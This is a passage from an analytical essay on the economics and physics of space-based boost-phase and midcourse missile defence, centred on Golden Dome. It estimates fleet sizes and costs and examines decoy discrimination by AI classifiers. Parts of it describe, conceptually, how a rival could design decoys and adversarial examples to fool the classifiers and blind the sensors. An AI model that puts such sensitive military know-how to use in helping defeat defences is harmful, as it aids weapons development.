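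The North Korean missile is hypothetical, and North Korea may not be able to build one that burns for only 100 seconds. The Sarmat is a heavy liquid-fuel missile that probably burns for about 245 seconds, and the table allows interceptors another 100 seconds while it releases its warheads. The extra time keeps the fleet small, but many warheads would already have been released when the interceptor arrived. With a release time of 30 seconds, hitting all 34 Sarmats before their engines stopped would take about 5,500 satellites.

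Most of the model's simplifications understate the fleet needed. It allows one interceptor per missile, so a second shot at each would double the fleet. It also assumes that interceptors reach full speed instantly. If they needed 40 seconds of steady acceleration, they would lose 80 kilometers of reach, and the Hami fleet would grow from about 27,000 to about 35,000. The fleet covers a launch from only one field, but China has another 120 silos at Yumen, a few hundred kilometers from Hami, so many of the same satellites would have to cover both. The formula for the latitude band is approximate, though Canavan and Teller found that it agreed with more exact calculations to within 10 to 20 percent.

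Other estimates are higher. CBO's is 780 satellites per missile, which allows for two shots. *The spreadsheet behind the Golden Dome sticker shock* (Erwin, 2025) reports that Todd Harrison's public simulator gives about 1,000 per missile, or 5,000 interceptors against five missiles launched together and 250,000 against 250. Harrison's fleet covers the whole globe, while the one in the Hami case leaves out the higher latitudes where Russia has its silos. Harrison's result also changes a great deal with small changes in the altitude at which an interceptor has to hit its target.

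### Release time and automatic firing

AI might shorten the release time. Cutting it from 45 seconds to 15 increases an interceptor's reach at Hami from 605 to 725 kilometers. The area an interceptor covers grows with the square of its reach, so the fleet can be 30 percent smaller. Even a release time of zero would require about 19,600 satellites, 41 percent fewer than at 45 seconds. The cut from 45 seconds to 15 makes a larger difference against missiles that burn out quickly. In the North Korean case, it shrinks the fleet by 58 percent, because the interceptor starts with only 55 seconds to reach the missile and gains another 30.

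Part of the release time is spent waiting for the missile to rise above the clouds. A 2003 study by the American Physical Society assumed that clouds could hide a missile until it was 7 kilometers up. A solid-fuel missile takes about 30 seconds to climb that high, and the study allowed 15 more seconds to work out what it was and where it was heading. If those numbers still hold, AI that did all the analysis instantly would cut the release time to 30 seconds rather than 15, and would shrink the Hami fleet by 17 percent rather than 30.

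A 15-second release time also requires sensors that can detect a missile through clouds or soon after it leaves the ground. AI might help by picking out a faint signal that today's software misses, but the builder may also need new satellites with better detectors. According to FPRI, 15 seconds would require both a breakthrough in sensing and highly automated command and control. Its calculations suggest that CBO assumed a release time in that range, so CBO's count of 7,800 satellites may already reflect much of the reduction that AI could bring.

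A release time of 15 seconds leaves a person almost no time to decide whether to fire. The system might fire at a rocket carrying a weather satellite, or at a sounding rocket, which carries scientific instruments up and falls back to Earth. Suppose the shield's sensors observe 500 peaceful launches a year and its software misclassifies one in a thousand as an attack. The shield would shoot at a peaceful rocket about once every two years, and some of those rockets would belong to other nuclear powers.

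Better AI should make the shield less likely to mistake a harmless launch for a missile. It could learn how each type of rocket burns and climbs, and compare every launch with the schedules that countries announce. But a rival could exploit the automation by launching cheap research rockets whose exhaust resembles a missile's. Each time the shield fired at one, it would use up an interceptor, and the rival could complain that the shield's builder had attacked a scientific flight.

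The builder could also have people authorize automatic fire in advance, but only during a crisis. In peacetime a person would have to decide whether to fire, and the release time might go back to 45 seconds. A fleet of 22,985 satellites could then engage only about 77 of the 110 missiles. This might be acceptable if the builder plans to strike first, because it would know when to switch the system to automatic. A builder that fears a surprise attack would have to buy the larger fleet or trust the software all the time.

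### Can AI make 100,000 interceptors affordable?

*Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* estimates that a fleet of 100,000 interceptors could cost about $20 billion, a small fraction of the annual US defense budget. In this estimate, each interceptor weighs 1,000 kilograms and is launched on a reusable rocket for $100 per kilogram, so launches cost $10 billion in total. Making the interceptors at $100,000 each costs another $10 billion.

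The inputs in the think tank's report give a very different total. Each satellite in the report weighs 715 kilograms and costs $1.3 million to make, and launching it on a Falcon 9 costs about $4,200 per kilogram. Building and launching one costs about $4.3 million, so 100,000 cost $430 billion. Each year, about a fifth of the satellites need replacing, which costs another $86 billion.

The next table changes one price at a time, keeping the weight at 715 kilograms.

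| Price of each interceptor | Launch price per kg | First 100,000 satellites | Replacements per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.3 million | $4,200 | $430 billion | $86 billion |
| $100,000 | $4,200 | $310 billion | $62 billion |
| $1.3 million | $100 | $137 billion | $27 billion |
| $100,000 | $100 | $17 billion | $3.4 billion |

The interceptor's price falls mainly because of AI, and the launch price falls because of reusable rockets. The rockets alone would save $293 billion, and AI alone would save $120 billion. Neither alone would bring the cost close to $20 billion, because at $4,200 per kilogram even a free interceptor would cost $3 million to launch.

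This comparison depends heavily on the starting price. According to TWZ, CBO puts the average satellite at $22 million with launches at $500 per kilogram, and launches account for less than 5 percent of the total. At that price, 100,000 satellites would cost $2.2 trillion. Almost all of the saving would have to come from cheaper interceptors, whose price would have to fall by a factor of about 200 to reach $100,000 each.

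The essay may also overestimate how many satellites the shield needs. Its shield is meant to stop a salvo from one surviving submarine, and it assumes 10,000 satellites for each missile, so stopping ten would take 100,000. CBO's constellation is meant to stop ten with 7,800. The first 7,800 would cost about $34 billion at the think tank's prices and $172 billion at CBO's. A builder facing only the few missiles that survived its first strike could therefore afford the shield even at a much higher price per satellite than the essay assumes.

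### What an interceptor costs to make

Both low prices are based on Brilliant Pebbles. In 1991 the US General Accounting Office, now the Government Accountability Office, put the cost of 4,600 interceptors at $1.6 billion, plus $0.9 billion for their "lifejackets", the satellite bodies that powered and protected them. Together, an interceptor and its lifejacket cost $543,000, or about $1.3 million in 2026 dollars. Integration, project management and contract fees added $3.9 billion, more than the hardware.

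AI could take over much of that office work, but the $1.3 million already excludes it, so a cut to $100,000 has to come from the hardware. The essay's expected savings come from mass production and from automating most of the remaining intellectual work. Its guess is a final price between $50,000 and $200,000, because the sensors' optics and chips would stay expensive and people would still do some of the assembly. At $100,000, everything that AI cannot make cheaper could cost at most 8 percent of the starting price in total.

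Mass production would lower the price even without AI. Aircraft makers found long ago that the cost per plane falls by a fairly steady percentage each time their total output doubles. If interceptors became 15 percent cheaper with each doubling, increasing total output from 4,600 to 100,000 would cut the price of each from $1.3 million to about $630,000. AI would then have to cut the price by another factor of six.

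The essay estimates that AI would cut the price of a ground-based interceptor missile from $70 million to $3 million. It expects little change in the cost of the $21 million silo, which takes manual labor and materials to build, so the missile and silo together would become only 74 percent cheaper, compared with 96 percent for the missile alone. The essay suggests keeping several interceptors together to share the cost of the silo.

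The essay's orbital estimate starts from the price of a small satellite but assumes a much heavier one. A Brilliant Pebbles interceptor weighed about 45 kilograms and its lifejacket between 9 and 45, so the whole satellite would have weighed less than 100 kilograms. The essay's satellite weighs 1,000 kilograms. At the same price per kilogram, it would cost $15 million to $25 million, a range that happens to include CBO's figure. Scaling the price by weight overstates the error, since most of the extra weight is propellant, which is much cheaper than sensors. But a larger rocket motor and a body strong enough to carry it would also add to the cost.

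FPRI also pairs a light satellite's price with a heavy satellite's weight, but it does so deliberately, to be generous to the builder, and says the $1.3 million figure is unlikely to be achieved. Its other examples cost far more. In 2025, the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton proposed a fleet of 2,000 small interceptors for about $25 billion, or just under $12 million each, including development but not launch. The SM-3 Block IIA, a missile that US Navy ships fire at ballistic missiles, costs about $30 million. The kill vehicle, the part of the current ground-based interceptor that hits the warhead, cost about $60 million in today's money. The Pentagon bought the last two in small numbers, so their prices probably overstate the cost of a mass-produced interceptor, but nobody has yet built an interceptor for close to $1.3 million.

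### Cheaper rockets and heavier interceptors

Launch prices have already fallen a long way without much help from AI. Older studies assumed $9,800 to $10,600 per pound, or about $22,000 per kilogram, according to Defense News' *Golden Dome costs driven by interceptors, not launch, analysts say* (2025). In CBO's estimates based on those studies, launches made up about 40 percent of the cost of an interceptor fleet. SpaceX brought the price down mainly by reusing its boosters. It charges $74 million for a Falcon 9 that can carry 17,500 kilograms, or about $4,200 per kilogram. Its own cost per flight may be as low as $15 million, or $857 per kilogram, so a state that owned the rockets or bargained well could pay much less than $4,200 before any new rocket entered service. But the US Air Force paid about 50 percent more than civilian customers in 2020, presumably because of extra security.

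A launch price of $100 per kilogram depends on Starship, the much larger rocket that SpaceX wants to make fully reusable. Lair, Lewis and Stein leave Starship out because they expect SpaceX to use it mostly for its own internet satellites and for data centers in space. The AI industry could therefore compete for rockets with the missile shield.

AI might save more on launches by making the satellites lighter. In the design behind the 715-kilogram figure, the fueled kill vehicle weighs 95 kilograms, the booster that accelerates it weighs 415, and the lifejacket weighs 205. If AI halved the weight of the kill vehicle and the other parts shrank in proportion, the satellite would be about 360 kilograms lighter. That would save $1.5 million at today's launch price, which is more than the interceptor's assumed price. At $100 per kilogram, it would save only about $36,000.

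Cheap launches would also make faster interceptors practical. An interceptor that flies at 8 kilometers per second reaches much farther, so the Hami fleet needs only 7,094 of them with a release time of 30 seconds. But each satellite weighs 5,420 kilograms because of the propellant, and the fast fleet costs $171 billion, against $118 billion for the slower type. If launches cost $100 per kilogram and both kinds of interceptor cost $1.3 million to make, the fast fleet would cost about $13 billion and the slow one about $37 billion. The faster interceptor would certainly cost more to make, but its fleet would still be cheaper even if each interceptor cost several times as much as a slower one.

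The US Space Force seems interested in fast interceptors. Erwin reports that it asked companies for prototypes that could change their velocity by 10 kilometers per second. The physicist David Wright has estimated that an interceptor with a speed of 9.9 kilometers per second would weigh nearly 20 tons. Launching 20 tons would cost about $84 million at the Falcon 9 price and $2 million at $100 per kilogram.

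Cheap rockets help the builder of the constellation much more than they help a rival that launches decoys on missiles it already owns. The rival benefits only if it wants to put its own weapons into orbit. But the builder's advantage comes from rocketry, and a lead in AI is neither necessary nor sufficient for it.

### Replacing and controlling the satellites

Because the satellites last only about five years, the rate of production limits how large the fleet can become:

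largest fleet = satellites built per year × years each one lasts

A builder that makes 2,000 interceptors a year can never have more than 10,000 in orbit. Maintaining a fleet of 100,000 takes 20,000 replacements a year, or about 55 a day. A Falcon 9 could carry 24 of the 715-kilogram type, so the replacements alone would take more than 800 launches a year. *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* also predicts that production lines and launch rates will determine how long the shield takes to build. It estimates that construction will take three to five years and warns that mass production depends on practical factory knowledge that AI may not have.

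Making satellites last longer would help as much as building them faster. Doubling their life from five years to ten would halve the number of replacements. AI could predict failures, choose which satellites to move, and save propellant, but air resistance would still pull the satellites down. Stronger thrusters or more fuel would add weight. Satellites in a higher orbit would last longer, but their interceptors would be farther from their targets.

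Refueling is another possibility, and AI pilots could handle thousands of dockings better than human operators could. In its report, the think tank doubts that refueling makes sense for this kind of fleet. Every interceptor would need a fuel port, every docking would risk an accident, and other parts would still fail. With thousands of nearly identical satellites, launching a replacement may be simpler.

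One benefit of the satellites' short lifetime is that replacements can carry a better sensor if the rival finds a weakness in the current one. At the normal rate of replacement, a fifth of the fleet would have the new sensor after one year and the whole fleet after five. Replacing the satellites faster would require spare factories and rockets.

Controlling the fleet is the part of the job best suited to AI. The satellites have to avoid collisions, keep their spacing and report faults. During an attack, they also have to divide up the targets within seconds. If 110 interceptors were in reach of 110 missiles and each picked a target at random, about 40 missiles would have no interceptor assigned to them, because others would have two or more. A central program, or satellites that share their choices, could assign each missile its own interceptor. Ordinary software can do this when the positions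 of all the interceptors and missiles are known. AI might be more useful when some satellites have failed, some messages have not arrived and it is unclear which missiles the first shots hit.

Guetlein calls command and control Golden Dome's "secret sauce", and nine companies are helping to develop the network, according to DefenseScoop. The first two large tests ran the system over longer distances than the Pentagon had tried before, and larger tests should follow over the next year if Congress provides the money. SpaceX already manages about 10,500 Starlink internet satellites, though sending internet traffic is much easier than hitting missiles.

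Good control software could make the shield work much better, but automating the operators' jobs would save little money. CBO estimates that the interceptor layer would cost $723 billion to buy over 20 years and $20 billion to operate. Even if AI did all the operating for free, the layer's total cost would fall by less than 3 percent.

### Golden Dome's limit on cost

Guetlein has said that price will decide whether the United States builds boost-phase interceptors. In April 2026 he told a House subcommittee that the program did not yet know whether it could build them at scale and affordably, according to Defense One's *Space-based missile defense may cost too much for Golden Dome* (2026). If it can't, he said, the interceptors will not go into production. In May he said at an industry event that the main obstacle was cost and scale, not physics, and that "I cannot bankrupt the nation",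 as Payload's *Guetlein* reports. He wants companies to simplify their designs.

He also argues that CBO took the cost of decades-old technology and multiplied it. That may be fair, since a new factory could make interceptors much more cheaply than one would expect from the old programs. He said CBO had not asked his office for details, but CBO says the Pentagon refused to brief it. DefenseScoop reports that Senate appropriators want an independent estimate within 90 days of their bill becoming law.

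Even very cheap interceptors would strain the current budget. At $1.3 million per interceptor, a fleet for Hami with a release time of 30 seconds would cost $118 billion to build and launch and $23.5 billion a year to maintain. Three years after its completion, the fleet would have used up the $185 billion that Guetlein expects Golden Dome to cost over ten years, leaving nothing for radars, ground-based interceptors or the rest of the system.

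For now, the Pentagon is paying for prototypes. Its competition has four stages and $3.2 billion in prizes, the Arms Control Association reports. Each team that passes the flight test starting in 2027 receives $126 million, and the first to pass gets another $40 million. Contracts for a full constellation would come later, if Guetlein's office judges it feasible. The flight test can show that an interceptor flies, but it provides little evidence about whether a factory can make thousands of them cheaply, which is what Guetlein says he needs to know.

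He has also told Congress that there are other options. CBO's system would cost $448 billion over 20 years without the space-based interceptors, according to Defense One (2026). In November 2025, the Space Force asked companies for ideas for an orbital interceptor that hits its target in midcourse.

A midcourse interceptor has much more time to reach its target, so the builder needs far fewer satellites. If it could fly for ten minutes at 4 kilometers per second, it would reach 2,400 kilometers, and about one satellite in 19 would be in range at Hami's latitudes instead of one in 248. The release time would also matter much less, because 30 seconds is a small part of ten minutes, and a person could decide whether to fire. But by midcourse each missile may have released several warheads and dozens of decoys. The builder would save on satellites only if its sensors and software could tell the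 warheads from the decoys.

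## Decoys and the task of telling them from warheads

A balloon can travel beside a heavy warhead for twenty minutes because gravity accelerates both equally. Gravity pulls harder on a heavier object, but a heavier object also takes more force to accelerate, so its mass cancels out:

acceleration = (G × Earth's mass × object's mass ÷ distance²) ÷ object's mass = G × Earth's mass ÷ distance²

Air resistance strips away light decoys only in the last ten seconds or so before the warhead explodes, according to the American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025).

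### Decoys, disguises and sensors

The most obvious decoy is a replica, which looks like a warhead to the builder's sensors. The rival can also make the warhead look like a decoy, which engineers call anti-simulation. For example, it can enclose the warhead in a balloon and release empty balloons around it. The balloon also hides the warhead's exact position inside it, so an interceptor might hit the balloon and leave the warhead intact. A third approach is to make every object, including the warheads, look different from the others so that none stands out.

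Other countermeasures work mainly against radar. Chaff is a cloud of small reflective pieces that produces false echoes. Jammers transmit radio signals that drown out or imitate the real echo. *Two-Stage Multi-Frame Fusion Model for Radar Anti-Jamming Target Detection with Range-Doppler Maps* explains that the usual filters for removing jamming also weaken the target's echo when both come from the same direction. The missile also leaves debris, such as its spent upper stage, which the rival can break into pieces.

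According to the American Physical Society, US intelligence agencies judged in 1999 that Russia and China had worked on countermeasures for decades and would probably sell the technology.

Sensors can't weigh a distant object directly, so the builder has to judge it by its heat, motion and radar echo. An object's infrared brightness depends on its temperature, size and surface. A thin balloon warms and cools faster than a solid warhead as it moves between sunlight and shadow. *An Overview of Sensors for Long Range Missile Defense* concludes that infrared sensors can tell a balloon from a warhead when path and shape don't distinguish them, but that the rival can alter the balloon's heat signature by warming or cooling it.

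Motion gives other clues. A warhead that spins steadily flickers in a regular pattern, while debris usually tumbles. Radar can detect these movements as small shifts in the echo's frequency. It can also measure an object's length and sometimes form a rough image of it. *Space Target Classification Improvement by Generating Micro-Doppler Signatures Considering Incident Angle* describes both methods for the midcourse phase.

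### How many objects the builder has to shoot at

Suppose the rival's missiles release 10 warheads and 90 decoys. The builder has a classifier, a program that sorts objects into types. It correctly flags 90 percent of the warheads but also flags 20 percent of the decoys by mistake:

objects to engage = 10 × 0.9 + 90 × 0.2 = 9 + 18 = 27

The shield fires at 27 objects, two-thirds of them decoys, and never fires at the tenth warhead.

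Now suppose the rival improves its decoys until the classifier does no better than chance. The classifier then flags the same share of decoys as of warheads, so catching nine warheads takes about 90 engagements. The builder has to fire at all 100 objects to be sure of engaging every warhead.

| Classifier | Warheads flagged | Decoys flagged | Objects to engage | Warheads missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
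| Perfect | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Flags 90% of warheads, 20% of decoys | 9 | 18 | 27 | 1 |
| Flags 90% of warheads, 50% of decoys | 9 | 45 | 54 | 1 |
| Chance, flags 90% of everything | 9 | 81 | 90 | 1 |
| Chance, flags everything | 10 | 90 | 100 | 0 |

Interceptors also miss. If each has an 80% chance of hitting its target, the 27 shots destroy 7.2 warheads on average. A second shot at every flagged object raises the average to 8.6 but uses 54 interceptors in total. More shots at these objects cannot destroy more than nine warheads, because the classifier did not flag the tenth.

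The current American system against ICBMs, Ground-based Midcourse Defense (GMD), has 44 interceptors. The American Physical Society expects GMD's operators to fire four or five at each object that might be a warhead. At that rate, they could engage only 8 to 11 objects, well short of the 27 in the example.

The false alarms also set the cost-exchange ratio between orbital interceptors and decoys:

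cost to the builder of one more decoy = share of decoys flagged × satellites needed per engagement × cost of each satellite

In the midcourse case at Hami, about one satellite in 19 is within reach, so the builder needs about 19 more satellites for each extra engagement. At $4.3 million each to build and launch, they cost about $82 million. If the classifier flags 20 percent of decoys as warheads, each additional decoy costs the builder an average of about $16 million. If that decoy cost the rival $1 million, the ratio of the builder's cost to the rival's would be about 16.

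To bring that ratio down to 1, the classifier would have to flag no more than about 1.2 percent of decoys as warheads. If satellites became 90 percent cheaper, it could flag 12 percent. The gains from cheaper satellites and better discrimination therefore multiply. Putting several small kill vehicles on each satellite would also help, because the builder could engage more objects without knowing which were real.

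### Combining sensors

AI could help the builder combine measurements from many sensors (sensor fusion). Suppose five sensors each flag 90 percent of warheads and 20 percent of decoys, and the shield fires at an object only when at least three sensors flag it. If the sensors' mistakes are independent, the shield would fire at 99.1 percent of warheads and 5.8 percent of decoys. In the example, the builder would engage about 15 objects and miss at least one warhead in only about one attack in twelve.

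The sensors' mistakes will often be correlated. If all five sensors measure heat, a decoy with the right temperature will fool all five, so the extra sensors will add almost nothing. The builder gains much more by combining heat, motion and radar measurements, because the rival's decoy then has to match a warhead on all three.

In *A Weighted Decision-Level Fusion Architecture for Ballistic Target Classification in Midcourse Phase*, Wei, Zhang and Zhang (2022) gave each of several radars a weight based on how reliable its data were at the time. This improved warhead recognition, but only in simulated data.

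AI may help most with deciding which dots from different sensors are the same object. Matching is difficult because the dots are close together, the objects move at several kilometers per second, and each sensor's clock and position are slightly off. One wrong match can attach a warhead's heat reading to a balloon's radar track.

### What classifiers can do in simulation

The classifier can also learn from examples. Engineers no longer have to write rules such as "warm objects that spin slowly are warheads", because a neural network can find patterns in thousands of labeled recordings. *Research progress on radar target recognition of ballistic missile* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, calls recognition one of the core problems of missile defense and reviews deep learning alongside older methods.

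*Physics-Informed Simulation and Time-Series Classification of Ground-Based Infrared Radiant-Intensity Sequences* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes a network trained to classify space objects by how their infrared brightness changes over time. The researchers simulated 5,120 recordings, each 80 seconds long, of cones, cylinders and similar shapes that either wobbled like a spinning top or tumbled. The network picked the correct class out of eight in 86 percent of cases, compared with 12.5 percent for guessing. The paper is about space objects in general, but telling a steady cone from a tumbling cylinder is also useful for finding warheads.

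In *A Multi-Dimensional Feature Fusion Recognition Method for Space Infrared Dim Targets*, Zhang, Rao and colleagues (2024) simulated a true target with debris and three kinds of decoy. Their method combines several measured features using rules and weights, without a neural network. They tested it alongside a neural network from an earlier study in five progressively harder scenes, and the results show how quickly performance can get worse.

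| Scene | True targets found, new method | True targets found, neural network |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (easiest) | 97.5% | 92.0% |
| 1 | 96.0% | 87.5% |
| 2 | 93.0% | 63.5% |
| 3 | 88.0% | 30.5% |
| 4 (hardest) | 62.5% | 28.5% |

In the easiest scene, the new method mistook only 0.5 percent of the other objects for the true target. With that performance, the builder in the example would engage about 10 objects and miss a warhead in one attack out of four. The method often confused one kind of decoy with another, and it recognized only 61 percent of balloons as balloons, but these mistakes would not waste any interceptors. In the hardest scene, the builder would miss nearly four of the ten warheads.

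*Ballistic missile target recognition technology based on track residuals* (Sun, Qin and colleagues, 2026) also uses modeled data, in this case trajectories. The researchers looked for a warhead among six decoys by comparing each object's observed track with a predicted one. They cite a 2024 conference paper on false targets that resist recognition, so researchers are publishing on how to defeat recognition as well as how to improve it.

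Real data are scarce. *ISAR Sequence Motion Modeling and Fuzzy Attitude Classification Method* notes that labeled data on space targets are hard to get and that deep learning does poorly with few samples. Newer AI may need fewer samples. *Large Language Models Can Achieve* (2025) explores whether general-purpose language models can recognize radar targets from a handful of examples without special training, partly because the field has so few public datasets. Militaries may have much better recordings than these researchers, so the published results probably understate what a government could build. But a government's recordings of a rival's decoys come mostly from flights the rival chose to make.

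### The limit set by the measurements

However good the AI, it can't use a difference that the sensors did not measure. Let d be the largest gap that any yes-or-no test of the measurements can produce between the share of warheads it flags and the share of decoys it flags. Statisticians call d the total variation distance. It follows that

share of decoys flagged ≥ share of warheads flagged − d

In the first example the gap is 0.7, so d must be at least 0.7. Suppose the rival improves its decoys until d is 0.1. Any classifier, even a superintelligent one, must then flag at least 80 percent of the decoys to catch 90 percent of the warheads, so the builder has to engage at least 81 objects.

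Better AI can help the builder reach this limit if its current software falls short. To exceed it, the builder needs new measurements, such as those from a different infrared band or from a sensor closer to the objects.

### Using lasers to reveal mass

The rival can imitate a warhead's heat and radar echo with a light object, but it can't make a light object heavy. A laser could exploit this by pushing each object slightly. A strong pulse vaporizes a thin layer of the surface, and the escaping vapor pushes the object in the opposite direction:

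change in speed = push ÷ mass

Suppose a pulse gives each object a push of 0.3 newton-seconds. This changes the speed of a 1-kilogram balloon by 30 centimeters per second and that of a 300-kilogram warhead by 1 millimeter per second. After 100 seconds, the push has shifted the balloon's position by 30 meters and the warhead's by 10 centimeters.

AI could choose which objects the laser pushes first and separate the resulting small movements from errors in the tracking data. It could not supply the laser's power or optics, and keeping a beam on a small object hundreds of kilometers away is a hard engineering problem. One laser testing 100 objects in 20 minutes would have only 12 seconds for each, and the interceptors would need part of those 20 minutes to reach their targets.

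The rival could respond with heavier decoys, but that would still help the builder. A missile that can carry dozens of balloons can carry only a few decoys as heavy as a warhead, and each takes up room that could have held another warhead.

The United States started a program to track objects and tell them apart using lasers carried by drones, though not necessarily by pushing the objects with the lasers. The American Physical Society judged that such a system would be complex to operate, and the Pentagon's 2022 budget request included no money for the program.

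### Designing decoys against a classifier

The rival wants to make d as small as possible. It could build its own model of the builder's sensors and classifier, simulate thousands of decoys, and keep the designs that the model most often misclassifies as warheads. It would then need to build and test only the best few.

Machine learning gives the rival another opening, called an adversarial example. This is an input that someone has changed slightly in order to make a classifier fail. Suppose a simple classifier takes 2,000 brightness readings, the number in each of Wang and colleagues' recordings, multiplies each by a weight and adds up the results. Let every weight have the same size, w, with some positive and some negative. If random noise shifts each reading by an amount e, most of the shifts cancel and the total moves by about

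√2,000 × w × e ≈ 45 × w × e

If someone who knows the weights chooses the direction of every shift, none of them cancel:

2,000 × w × e

The changes are each just as small, but their combined effect is about 45 times as large. Neural networks are more complicated, but small, well-chosen changes can add up in a similar way.

The calculation exaggerates what the rival could do in practice. The rival can change an object's surface, temperature and spin, but physics then determines all 2,000 readings together, so it can't set each one separately. It also doesn't know exactly where every sensor will be.

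Even so, adversarial examples exist in practice as well as in theory. *Investigation of the Robustness and Transferability of Adversarial Patches* covers patches that make infrared detectors miss a target. The researchers adjust each patch until the detector's confidence in the target drops toward zero and the network treats the target as background. They also study several viewing angles and whether a patch works against other detectors. Transfer to other detectors matters because the rival can usually only guess at the builder's classifier. The patches would be of little use in midcourse, where distant sensors see only a point of light, but the rival could adjust a decoy's heat or motion by the same method.

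The builder can respond by including adversarial examples in the training data and by combining sensors that rely on different physics. It can also change the classifier after the rival has finished its decoys. The rival may load decoys into missiles years before a war, while the builder can retrain its software overnight and keep the new version secret. The rival would then rely on decoys it had never tested against the current classifier. Faster AI makes this an advantage for the builder, provided it knows enough about the new decoys to train on them.

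Varying the decoys makes that knowledge harder to get. If 90 objects look alike and 10 look different, a program can find the odd group without ever having seen a warhead, but it can't do this if all 100 differ. AI could design a different set of decoys for every missile at little extra cost, so the builder would learn less from one missile about the next. Making many different decoys is slower than making copies of one, so the rival's factories would limit how much it could vary them.

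### Evidence that the rival controls

A classifier trained on a rival's past flights can learn only from what the rival let the defender see. Suppose the decoys in every test flight are slightly warmer than the warheads. The classifier learns to use that difference, and it correctly labels nearly all the recordings its engineers held back from training. In a war, the rival releases decoys at the same temperature as the warheads, and the classifier fails.

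Checking a classifier on separate recordings normally shows whether it has learned a general pattern or just memorized its examples. But here the same rival produced both sets of recordings, so a high score shows only that the classifier recognizes the rival's test decoys, and the rival can use different ones in wartime.

Telling buried unexploded bombs from scrap metal is a useful comparison. Nobody knows in advance what scrap a site will contain, so *A fully convolutional neural network to classify UXOs* (2026) simulates as many kinds as possible. This can work because nobody shapes scrap to fool a classifier. A missile defense can also train on a wide range of simulated decoys, but the rival will look for one outside that range. *Micro-Doppler-Coded Drone Identification* (2024), which concerns radar and drones, points out that learned classifiers need a lot of data and are easily confused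 by types they were not trained on.

The builder can add evidence that the rival does not control, such as stolen designs or test flights of its own copies. The rival also learns less about its real decoys if it flies misleading ones in tests. But the rival may not need many flights. The American Physical Society thinks that replicas might need flight tests, but that a state might be able to use ground facilities, where nobody else can watch, to test balloons that enclose warheads.

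### Flight tests of the American system

The American Physical Society found that the United States had succeeded in 11 of 20 attempts to intercept a target with GMD since 1999. Those tests were easier than a real attack. As of 2021, none had included complex countermeasures. When engineers added decoys, they made them much brighter or much dimmer than the target and programmed the interceptor in advance to use the difference. They timed every successful test so that the sun would light the target brightly against a dark background. Only two tests used ICBM-range targets, and none used several missiles at once.

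Each test costs $200 million to $300 million, so the Pentagon relies heavily on simulations. The agency that runs the program developed its own threat models, which the Defense Intelligence Agency has not validated. In 2021, the Pentagon's testing office said the countermeasures and debris in the simulations, among other things, lagged behind realistic threats. An AI trained in those simulations would become very good at beating threats that are easier than real ones.

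The society's panel of physicists and engineers asked whether the United States could stop one North Korean missile, or ten launched in quick succession. They concluded that its defenses have little capability now and probably will for the next 15 years. They left out the larger and more advanced forces of Russia and China, which would be harder to stop. The Pentagon's testers are more positive about easy cases, concluding in 2024 that GMD, with all its sensors working, has shown that it can defend the country against a small number of missiles with simple countermeasures.

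Fifteen years is a long time at the current pace of AI, and better software could fix some of the problems that the panel lists, such as GMD's limited ability to combine infrared data from the interceptor with radar data from the ground. But other problems are physical. The interceptor's sensors can see the objects only for about the last minute before impact, and only as points until the last few seconds. One important radar has a field of view too narrow to watch several missiles at once.

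A newer radar in Alaska can watch several missiles, but its longer wavelength gives less detail. In June 2025 it tracked a live target representing an ICBM for the first time and passed data to GMD for a simulated interception, according to DVIDS's *Long Range Discrimination Radar (LRDR) successfully tracks ballistic missile during test (FTX-26a)*. Tracking an object is a necessary step, but it does not show whether the object is a warhead.

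The rival could also blind the sensors. A one-megaton nuclear explosion at an altitude of 400 kilometers would create a cloud of electrically charged gas more than 400 kilometers across, and many radars would have trouble tracking anything behind it. The panel thinks such explosions could defeat any current or planned midcourse defense. AI could fill short gaps in tracking by predicting where each object should reappear, but it can't classify an object without a signal from it.

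### Are some of these problems too hard for any computer?

Edward Geist, a researcher at RAND, argues in his 2023 book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* that some sensor-fusion problems are too hard for any computer. He focuses mainly on a disarming first strike, which requires finding hidden submarines and mobile missiles. Karadeniz's review of the book (2025) describes Geist's view that weapons keep escaping detection through ambiguity, movement and complicated surroundings, even as sensors improve. Fearon, in his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, reports Geist's stronger claim that theoretical computer science makes it certain that even artificial general intelligence could not solve these fusion problems. Fearon attributes this to a combination of complexity and missing information, and thinks much the same argument applies to missile defense.

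Computational complexity and missing information are different obstacles. Computer scientists usually judge how hard a problem is by its worst cases. *Missile Defense is NP-Complete* discusses one hard problem, assigning interceptors to targets to prevent as much damage as possible. NP-complete means, roughly, that nobody knows a method that solves every large case quickly, and that a fast method for this problem would also solve thousands of other famous problems quickly.

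But a defense would lose very little if its assignment of interceptors to targets came within a few percent of the best possible. One simple method gives each interceptor in turn to the target where it adds the most expected benefit. Mathematicians have proved that this method achieves at least half of the best possible result, and it usually does much better.

The number of possibilities is also a poor guide to difficulty. If two sensors each see 100 objects, there are about 10^158 ways to match one sensor's detections to the other's. A standard algorithm finds the best match in roughly a million steps, which takes an ordinary computer a fraction of a second. With three or more sensors, the problem is hard in the worst case, but tracking programs regularly find good answers by approximation. The worst case therefore doesn't show that the cases a shield would face are hard.

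Geist's argument has more force here than in most uses of computers, such as planning delivery routes, because a rival can arrange its decoys to cause as much confusion as possible. The rival would still have to find an arrangement that is hard for the defense builder's particular software and then produce it with real objects in space. Showing that it can do this would require evidence about typical clouds of decoys, which a proof about the worst case does not provide.

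Missing information is the more serious obstacle. If an empty balloon and a balloon with a warhead inside give the same readings, d is zero and unlimited computing power does not help. This conclusion depends on which sensors the builder has, but not on any unproved idea in computer science. A laser that pushed both balloons might tell them apart within minutes, and the rival would then need heavier decoys.

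## More missiles, manoeuvring warheads and routes around the shield

A rival that doubts its decoys can build more missiles instead. A boost-phase interceptor destroys itself when it hits, so stopping each extra missile uses up at least one. To have that one within range, the defender has to keep a few hundred more interceptors in orbit.

### The price of one more missile

In FPRI's model, the fleet grows in proportion to the number of missiles launched together from one area, so dividing the fleet by that number gives the number of interceptors needed for each added missile. At Hami, that is 209 interceptors with a release time of 15 seconds, 248 with 30 seconds and 300 with 45 seconds. Building and launching them costs between $0.9 billion and $1.3 billion. *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* projects much lower prices of $100,000 to make an interceptor and $100 per kilogram to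 launch it. At those prices, a 715-kilogram interceptor would cost about $171,500 in orbit, and the interceptors for each added missile would cost only $36 million to $51 million.

The next table compares Hami with the other two cases in the model, using a release time of 30 seconds.

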